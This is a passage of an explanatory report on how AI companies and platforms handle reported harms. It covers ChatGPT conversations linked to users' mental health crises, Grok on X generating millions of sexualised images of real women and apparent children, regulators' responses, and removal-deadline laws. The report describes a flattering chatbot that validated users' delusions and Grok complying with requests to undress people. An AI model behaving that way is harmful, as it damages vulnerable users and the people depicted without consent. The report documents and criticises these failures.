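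Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused each crisis, but such cases are unlikely to surface in a public outcry. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret sees no fault to report, and someone who has recovered may be too ashamed to post screenshots.

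Complaints are even less likely to reveal a problem when it is rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. This estimate counts people who showed signs, not people whom ChatGPT had harmed. If one in 10,000 people who encounter a problem posts about it, an annoying tone that 20% of users notice would produce 16,000 posts, while a problem affecting 0.07% would produce 56. If shame cuts the posting rate to one in 100,000, there would be about six posts about the rarer problem, probably each describing a different delusion.

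Public outcry also reflects what people like, which is not always what is good for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, thousands of users reportedly objected to the loss of older models, and within about a week Altman announced that GPT-4o was back for all paying users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. They had a fair claim to a product they were paying for, and many presumably used GPT-4o without trouble. But the same kind of pressure that had led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic model in April now led it to bring back a model that was more validating than GPT-5. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

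Friends and strangers sometimes notice problems that a user does not. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said that after the April update he found at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence and consciousness in his inbox each day as usual. This is only an anecdote, but a company could collect such reports by letting people raise concerns about someone else's use of its product.

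A company can also look for harms that nobody reports. OpenAI's safety team got the 0.07% figure by analysing a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 users would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, enough to reveal a problem that might produce only a handful of public complaints. But this method requires software or staff to examine private conversations, and it will still miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as the reports that Doe's stalker sent to her family.

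## Reports about Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

In the last days of 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results in public replies. Journalists were asking the company about the images by 2 January 2026. X first limited the feature six or seven days later, and on 14 January it announced that nobody could make such edits through Grok's public account.

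Elon Musk's company xAI should have been able to contain the images easily. It made Grok and owned X, so it controlled the model, the account that posted the images and the platform on which they spread. The people pictured could only report images one by one, while xAI could have switched off image editing at any time.

### Warnings in 2025

Grok had produced similar images eight months earlier. On 6 May, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* that users could reply to a woman's photograph with "remove her clothes" and Grok would post a version of her in a bikini or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed this first. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok then began answering such requests with "I can't help with that". Press coverage apparently prompted the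 change, but by the end of the year the same kind of request worked again.

In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to Grok Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a coalition of consumer, privacy and children's groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The request was not addressed to xAI, so it was a warning but not a report to the deployer. An expert quoted in Vicens and Satter's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (2026) had also warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised".

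The August version was a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In December the company built image editing into X itself, where a user could alter someone else's picture with one click.

### The first complaints and the replies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that tested OpenAI's web form, dates the surge to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the one-click feature (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from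 that day to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | A woman in Rio de Janeiro | Sees users asking Grok to undress her |
| 2 January | The BBC | Publishes a woman's complaint and xAI's automatic reply |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 5 January | European Commission | Calls the images illegal |
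| 8 or 9 January | X | Limits image-making through Grok's X account to paying users |
| 9 January | X and xAI | Answer Ofcom |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X | Announces a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing through Grok's account |
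| 16 January | California's attorney general | Orders X and Grok to stop making such images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Announces an investigation |

The woman in Rio, a musician named Julie Yukari, had posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she found requests to Grok among her notifications. Another woman told Cress, in *Woman felt 'dehumanised'*, that the images had reduced her to a sexual stereotype. A third wrote on X on 5 January, "Immediately delete this." X does not appear to have published how long it took to act on reports from the people depicted, so outsiders cannot calculate its response time for them.

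Journalists immediately received an automatic reply reading "legacy media lies", though The New York Times received no answer. When the BBC asked again on 12 January, X pointed it to a statement from the start of the month (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*).

In that statement, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X told TechSpot that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. This policy left the feature running and dealt with users after they had made an image.

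X may also have had a commercial reason to wait. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that X had seen the highest engagement in its history over four days. Bier did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the traffic. Still, X was gaining traffic, whereas OpenAI's users were ridiculing its product when it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update.

### Regulators' letters

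Ofcom gave X four days to explain how it was protecting people in Britain, and X met the deadline (Ofcom, 2026). Companies have good reason to answer Ofcom, which can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But because the deadline was for an explanation, X could meet it without doing anything to limit the images.

The public cannot check what X promised. Ofcom refused a request for its letter to X because the law forbids disclosing information about a business under investigation without consent (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It also withheld X's answer.

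By mid-January, officials in 11 jurisdictions had condemned or started investigating X or Grok, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that a complaint reached India's IT minister on 2 January. India's government was among the first to investigate. Ireland's regulator took the matter to the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that Grok had produced such material before.

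In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it planned to prevent these images. They acknowledged that other AI products had similar problems but thought Grok deserved special attention because it made the images so easy to produce and spread, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

The timing suggests that official pressure mattered. X introduced its first limit on the day of Ofcom's deadline or the day before, and its second on the day California opened its investigation. But two countries had just blocked Grok and the press was covering the story widely, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one letter. X has not said what prompted the limits.

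### What each restriction changed

The first limit made image-making through Grok's account on X a paid feature. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January and CCDH to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones. Requiring payment details would make users easier to identify. The number of images fell sharply after the change.

The share of revealing images also fell. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. By 13–14 January the figure was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its ban only on the evening of 14 January, so it had probably begun to filter requests earlier. A paywall alone would reduce the number of images, but it would lower the share of revealing ones only if paying customers requested them less often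 than other users did.

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the two restrictions of 14 January. X stopped everyone, including paying users, from using the Grok account to edit real people into bikinis and similar clothing. It also blocked users in places where such images are illegal from generating them through either the account or the Grok tab inside X. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules differed between the account and the tab. X did not list the places where the geographical block applies, which makes it hard for outsiders to test.

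The ban on the public account worked fairly well. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, although it would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics, working with the magazine WIRED, found could depict full nudity and sex acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who looked like minors, and it reported the images to French regulators.

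Reuters ran the most detailed test, which The Independent described in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok made-up stories in which the person pictured had not consented.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
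|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the journalists had told Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Reuters could not tell whether the lower figure in the second round was due to a change at xAI. If nothing had changed and the prompts were equally difficult, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

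ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts, so their developers had already built the safeguard that Grok lacked. Because the test did not cover full nudity, it gives no evidence about the most serious images.

WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website five months after the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

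### What an hour of delay cost

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January inclusive. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. CCDH's definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and images showing sexual fluids. Staff checked the images of apparent children by hand and found 101.

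Scaling up from the sample gives 3,002,712 sexualised images in 11 days. The cost of an hour's delay is that total divided by the length of the period:

3,002,712 / 264 hours ≈ 11,400 images an hour

The New York Times made its own estimate, which counted only sexualised images of women and cautiously put them at 41% of the 4.4 million images. Conger and colleagues used AI models to analyse 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, checked some by hand, and applied the result to all 4.4 million.

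| Estimate | Images counted | Hours | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised, any person | 264 | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| CCDH | Sexualised, apparent children | 264 | 23,338 | 88 |
| New York Times | Sexualised, women | 216 | 1.8 million | 8,300 |

Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's main figure. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 115 images an hour. The error is proportionally larger for images of children because the sample contained only 101 of them, which is consistent with roughly 70 to 105 an hour.

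Mistakes by the classifier could matter more. CCDH gives it an F1 score of 95%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the classifier flagged. If *p* is precision and *r* is recall,

F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*)

Missed images and false alarms cancel out in the total if they are equally common, but in the worst case all the errors are of one kind. If the classifier missed nothing, an F1 of 95% means a precision of about 90%, so CCDH would have counted about 10% too many images. If it raised no false alarms, CCDH would have missed about 10%. The true rate would then lie between about 10,300 and 12,600 an hour, provided the classifier did as well on these images as in testing.

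The biggest unknown is how many of the images were made without consent. CCDH did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so its total includes bikini pictures that people requested of themselves, edits of pictures that were already sexualised, and images of people who do not exist. Even if only one image in ten was abusive, Grok produced more than 1,100 abusive images for each hour of delay.

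Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, identified about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. That is about 60 an hour, compared with the thousands an hour TechSpot reported, but Copyleaks counted only the images it observed and called its estimate conservative.

CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. But the New York Times got a figure of the same order of magnitude from separate data, so bias at CCDH is unlikely to explain the size of its figure. Independent checks depend on access to X, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked research on such images by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

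X took about three days to impose its first limit after Ofcom contacted it. At the two estimated rates, Grok would have posted 600,000 to 820,000 sexualised images in that time, or 1.2 to 1.6 million in the six days from the BBC's report. These totals are approximate because they use the average rate for the whole period, and the number of images varied from day to day. Switching the feature off would also have stopped about 6,100 other images an hour, but people who wanted those could have waited a week or used another tool.

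### Reporting one image at a time

Someone who wants X to remove an image must know that it exists. Yukari found out because users had made their requests under her post. PetaPixel relays reports that users also uploaded photographs from outside X for Grok to alter, and X would not have notified the people in them. Each new request also produced a new image, so getting one image removed did not prevent others from being made.

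Moderators could not have kept up either, whereas X could have switched off image editing with one decision. By CCDH's estimate, Grok posted about 190 sexualised images a minute. If a moderator needed one minute to judge each image, X would have needed 190 moderators working at all times, or about 800 people on 40-hour weeks.

On 15 January, a week after CCDH's sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 images of apparent children in its sample were still public, according to Holyrood. If the sample is representative, about 6,700 such images were still public across X. The figures don't show who removed the other 72 sampled images, or whether anyone had reported the 29.

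Even when a platform removes an image quickly, people have already seen it and perhaps copied it. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed X's restrictions but objected that protection was still coming after the abuse. Ofcom's rules are meant to protect people earlier by requiring a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Ofcom is investigating whether X did so.

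### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

The AI company has since become a SpaceX subsidiary and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such images have no place on X or in Grok, and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The company says it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

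The ban came 12 days after the BBC's report, so "promptly" overstates how fast the company acted, and the ban did not cover the app or website. The company is right that the users who made these requests bear responsibility, but that does not settle whether it should have built a tool that complied. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

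Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the company left out safeguards on purpose, and that Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" meant underage. The state also argues that limiting the feature to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both states rely heavily on press investigations, so the journalists who got automatic replies in January eventually helped bring the matter to court.

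Victims are also suing, and in August a fourth person joined a case, alleging that someone had used Grok to turn her childhood photographs into abuse material (Chen, 2026, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*). In September a survivor of child abuse made a similar allegation, and Musk denied being aware of Grok ever producing "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

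His denial was about what he knew. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had already announced on 8 January, in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims. According to Clubic, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing before its stock market listing.

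Ofcom's case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The remaining work includes examining X's systems for handling reports and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission appears to have announced a decision by December.

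Ofcom also found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X. When Ofcom raised this, X changed its systems immediately. The fault was narrow and had an obvious fix, but the response suggests that X can act quickly when a regulator tells it exactly what is wrong.

British law would still have two gaps in a similar emergency. Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover images made that way, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom also cannot order a platform to suspend a feature during an investigation. It can ask a court for interim measures, but it needs almost as much evidence as for a full order. *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026), suggested a power to require interim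 action in urgent cases, with safeguards. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have made about 270,000 more sexualised images for each day spent preparing a court application in January.

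## Deadlines for removing reported images: platform records, the law and an audit of X

In January 2026, while Grok was altering women's photographs, US federal law set no deadline for X to remove a reported intimate image. Since May, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours. Nobody appears to have measured whether they meet that deadline, but a 2024 experiment on X suggests that legal pressure matters. Within 25 hours, X removed every nude image that researchers reported under copyright law, but it left up every copy they reported as non-consensual nudity.

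### Fifty reports to X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether the choice of reporting route affects how fast X removes a nude image. They used a generative model to make nude pictures of five invented women and posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. They then used five more accounts, each in the name of one of the women, to report the posts.

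The researchers reported half of the posts under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity and the other half under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that makes platforms promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. They submitted a separate web form for each image. In the nudity reports, the supposed victim wrote that the photo showed her and that she did not consent to its being posted. In the DMCA reports, she wrote that she owned the copyright and did not consent. The researchers then watched the posts for three weeks.

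| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 | None removed |
| What happened to the five accounts that posted them | Temporary suspension and an email about the report | Nothing |

If the average counted only the removed images, X's response time for the whole experiment would be 20.3 hours, even though half of the images were still up at the end.

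X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, since pictures of the same woman all disappeared within minutes of each other. The 25 removals are therefore closer to five independent decisions than to 25. Even so, the result is unlikely to be luck, because if X had picked five of the ten posting accounts at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance (0.4%) of picking exactly the five reported for copyright.

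But the experiment can't isolate the effect of a legal penalty, because the two reporting procedures also differed in other ways. The researchers sent the copyright reports about a week later than the others and put more information in them, including a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal statement. In an earlier trial, X had answered a short copyright message by asking for more details.

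The audit of X was also small. The posting accounts had about 34 followers each and their posts averaged eight views, so X might respond differently to an image that thousands of people are sharing. The five invented women in the images were all young and white, so the results don't show whether X treats reports from other people the same way.

To limit the harm from posting fake nude images, Li and colleagues used facial recognition software and reverse image searches to check that no face matched a real person. They did nothing to promote the posts except add common pornographic hashtags. They chose X partly because, unlike Reddit, it has no volunteer moderators who would have had to look at the pictures. Their 25 copyright reports were also fictitious, but added little to the more than 150,000 that X receives each year. The university's review board did not regulate the study because it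 technically involved no human subjects. The researchers cite this as a reason not to rely on such boards alone for ethical guidance.

### Why the copyright reports worked

A platform that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice is protected from liability for its user's infringement. If it ignores the notice, the copyright owner can sue, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The DMCA also requires platforms to have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, which may be why X suspended the accounts.

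X faced almost no consequences for ignoring the nudity reports. Section 230, a US law from 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from copyright claims. X's policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of people who post non-consensual nudity, but no outsider could enforce it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li as concluding that legal pressure works but platform goodwill doesn't.

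Part of the difference may be that reports of non-consensual nudity are harder to judge than copyright notices. X allows consensual nudity, and a reviewer usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. With a copyright notice, the reviewer can check that it is complete and leave the user who posted the image to contest it. But X should still have answered the nudity reports or asked for evidence within three weeks, and it did neither.

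*A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, argues that copyright is a poor tool for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman has a claim to a selfie but usually not to a picture her former partner took. She may have no claim to an AI-generated picture unless someone made it from a photo she owned. X also forwards the reporter's name, email address and street address to the user who posted the image, which could endanger someone who is being stalked.

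### How a Take It Down request works

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* gives victims a route that does not depend on copyright. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The Act also made publishing such images a federal crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

The person in the image can ask for its removal, or can authorise someone else to ask. The request must be in writing and contain:

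- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact information.

When the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. In a preliminary test on X in 2024, Li and colleagues found that when they reported one copy of a picture, a duplicate stayed online, even when the same account had posted both.

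Platforms can find copies of an image by hashing, which turns the image into a digital fingerprint that software can compare with other uploads. Li and colleagues warn that this method can miss edited versions. A victim may therefore have to report a cropped or altered copy separately, which starts a new 48-hour period.

The act covers AI-generated images, which it calls digital forgeries, if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. But an "intimate" image under US law must show exposed private parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok made would fall outside the act.

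The deadline starts only when the request is valid. If a confusing form leads someone to omit a signature, the platform may not yet have a deadline. The act also does not require the platform to acknowledge a request or tell the victim the outcome. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the removal rules, suggests but does not require that platforms give each request a number and share status updates. This would have helped Jane Doe, whose report to OpenAI apparently had no case number.

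A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each counted as one violation, the 25 nudity reports that X ignored in 2024 could now cost it about $1.3 million. Victims can't sue a platform under the act for missing the deadline, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

### The first six months

Before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). After the law took effect, the agency warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its letter of 20 May, the FTC (2026) told each site that it appeared to lack a removal process and should contact the agency within 48 hours, but added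 that this was not a formal finding of a violation.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the act. For five of the 16, Indicator found no form that a person could use without logging in, which could shut out victims who have no account. Two of those companies said they would add such a form on 19 May.

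Indicator looked at the forms but did not check how long platforms took to remove anything. The forms can also be hard to find through a search engine. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the forms down the search results.

In September, the FTC advised people who had waited 48 hours without a removal or a reply to report the platform on a dedicated complaints site (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have sued or fined any platform over the removal duty, or published how many complaints it has received. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, but platforms still don't know how likely a fine is.

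Experts have questioned whether the FTC has the resources to enforce the act and how it will set its priorities, according to CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Repeating the 2024 audit through X's new form would show whether the law has changed anything at X, without requiring the FTC's cooperation.

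Victims would have a lot of work to do even if a platform always met the deadline. Li told Hindi that victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them, check the results and start again when a picture appears on another site.

### Notice and action in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours for removing reported images. Anyone, not just the person depicted, can report content as illegal to the service that hosts it. The sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and state that they are reporting in good faith. They must also give a name and email address, unless they are reporting child sexual abuse.

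The service must confirm receipt, decide in good time, and tell the sender what it decided and how to contest the decision. The user who posted the content is also entitled to reasons and an appeal. If a notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the service counts as knowing about the content and can lose its protection from liability unless it acts quickly. The DMCA creates similar pressure. Regulators can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

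Platforms must deal first with notices from trusted flaggers, though they do not have to agree with them. A national regulator can give this status to organisations that have expertise in a kind of illegal content, are independent of the platforms and report carefully. A trusted flagger must publish a yearly report on its notices, and can lose its status if too many are inaccurate.

For a victim, this can solve part of the problem Doe had with OpenAI. A specialist can write the notice in the form a platform needs, and the platform already has reason to take the sender seriously. But the victim must find a suitable organisation with time to take the case.

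It is difficult to tell how fast the system works because the median times that services report to the EU do not show how long the slower half of cases took. To judge a 48-hour rule, the public would need to know what share of all notices platforms dealt with within 48 hours.

The European Commission also runs a public database in which platforms record their reasons for each restriction. It includes the dates of the content and the restriction, but not the date of the notice. If someone posts an image on 1 March, the victim reports it on 10 March and the platform removes it on 11 March, the record shows a gap of ten days, although the platform responded in one day. The database also leaves out notices that a platform rejected or ignored, because they led to no restriction.

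### Shorter limits in India and a new law in Britain

India has much tighter deadlines. In February 2026 it cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government takedown order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about sensitive matters such as nudity or impersonation, it cut the limit from 24 hours to two, according to a government statement quoted by ThePrint. ThePrint also reports that members of a parliamentary committee had argued in 2025 that intimate images can go viral in just a few hours.

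Britain's Crime and Policing Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images. It received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes the limit as already binding, although parts of a British act often take effect after royal assent. The UK government announced that platforms that fail to act could face fines.

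| Place | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A valid request from the person depicted or their representative | 48 hours |
| European Union | A notice from anyone | No fixed number of hours |
| India | A complaint about a sensitive matter, such as nudity | 2 hours |
| India | A court or government order | 3 hours |
| United Kingdom | A valid report of a non-consensual intimate image | 48 hours |

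Because of India's three-hour limit, Meta has connected its systems to a government portal so that it can remove posts flagged there without a separate human review, according to The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*. Indian authorities ordered the removal of 298,000 links between March and July 2026, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). That averages about 80 an hour.

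These orders come from officials and cover many kinds of content, so they show little about how platforms treat victims. But they show that a company can meet a very short deadline by removing content before checking whether the order was right.

### Do deadlines make platforms remove too much?

Pfefferkorn fears that the Take It Down Act will have a similar effect. Platforms have little time and face large fines, and the act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith, so she expects them to take a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. People could abuse the act to target trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody gets treated worse online than he does.

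The incentive is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, *F* the fine for ignoring a genuine one, *q* the chance that the FTC imposes it, and *L* what the platform loses by removing a lawful image. A platform that cares only about money will remove the image when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *qF*)

Suppose that annoying an innocent user by removing their image costs the platform $50. If the platform is certain to be fined $53,088 for leaving up a non-consensual image, it should remove any image with more than a 0.09% chance of being non-consensual, which means nearly every reported image. If the FTC punishes only one violation in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 49%. Weak enforcement therefore reduces the risk of over-removal, but it also leaves victims waiting.

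An earlier German law, the Network Enforcement Act, required large social networks from 2018 to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and generally gave them seven days for less obvious cases. Networks that systematically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million. Critics predicted that the networks would delete whatever anyone complained about.

In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, according to the networks' reports. These rates should have been much higher if fear of fines had made deletion automatic.

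The figures can't show that over-removal was rare, though. Nobody outside the companies could check how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and a low removal rate may mean that many complaints were poor. Facebook counted only complaints made through a special form that was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for under-reporting complaints. Germany replaced most of the law in 2024, when it adapted its rules to the Digital Services Act.

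The German law dealt mainly with hate speech, threats and insults, whose legality often depends on context. Intimate images are a narrower category, and a reviewer can at least see whether an image shows nudity, so a short deadline is easier to defend. Consent is harder to judge, because a sex worker's own picture and a stolen one can look the same, and the person who reports an image may be lying about being in it.

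Wrongly removing an image also usually does less harm than leaving an abusive one up. A performer whose picture disappears for three days loses some income and may be able to post it again, whereas a victim can't recall copies that strangers have saved. The argument is weaker for political images, because a news photograph that returns after an election has lost much of its value.

Defenders of the act can also point to its wording. Requesters must sign their requests and give contact details, which should deter some abuse. The FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply". The act protects a platform from liability for removing an image only when the facts make the unlawful publication apparent, so it does not clearly cover removing images without looking at them.

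But the act gives users no way to appeal the removal of an image they posted. The DMCA lets them send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims, and the EU lets platforms stop processing notices from people who repeatedly send baseless ones. Adding these protections to the American law would not slow removals for genuine victims, because the platform could hide the image before hearing the appeal. Without them, a wrongly accused user has to rely on the platform's voluntary complaints process, and voluntary action did nothing for the nudity reports in 2024.

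### Chatbots and image generators

These deadlines fit social networks better than the AI systems that make the images. The definition in the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers a service if it is mainly a forum for content from users, or if publishing, hosting or making available non-consensual intimate images is a regular part of its business. It excludes email and most sites whose content does not come from users.

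X is clearly covered, so a victim can now use the act against a nude image that Grok posts there. A chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked is probably not a forum. The FTC's letters to the nudify sites suggest it will apply the second part of the definition to services that specialise in these images. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it does not make such images available as a regular part of its business, even if some users produce them. No court appears to have ruled on this.

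Coverage would not help much with a private image anyway. The act applies to an image "published on the covered platform", and a user who makes a deepfake in a private chat and saves it to a phone may never publish it there. The victim will usually learn of it only when the user sends it to someone or posts it somewhere else. The victim can then get that post removed by request, but the request doesn't require the AI company to close the user's account or stop its system from making another picture.

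The EU rules have a similar limit. The notice-and-action rules apply to services that store content for users, and they fit a shared ChatGPT conversation better than a private one. The Commission's decision in August to class ChatGPT as a very large search engine requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks, but it sets no deadline for answering a victim.

Other laws are meant to stop the images from being made. India requires services that offer AI generation tools to use technical measures against unlawful images, including non-consensual intimate ones, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Britain's new act makes it a crime to create or distribute nudification tools, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. UKTN reports that the act also requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content.

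Minnesota has banned nudification technology too, and xAI sued in July to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps and Grok's part in the trend but thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad. A ban has to distinguish a tool for undressing strangers from ordinary image-editing software that someone could misuse. A removal deadline avoids that problem because it applies to a particular picture, but the victim has to find the picture first.

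## Security researchers and the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors

Security researchers were setting deadlines for software companies, with no law behind them, long before the Take It Down Act gave platforms 48 hours to act. A researcher reports a vulnerability privately and publishes it when the deadline passes, even if the company hasn't fixed it, though most companies fix it before then.

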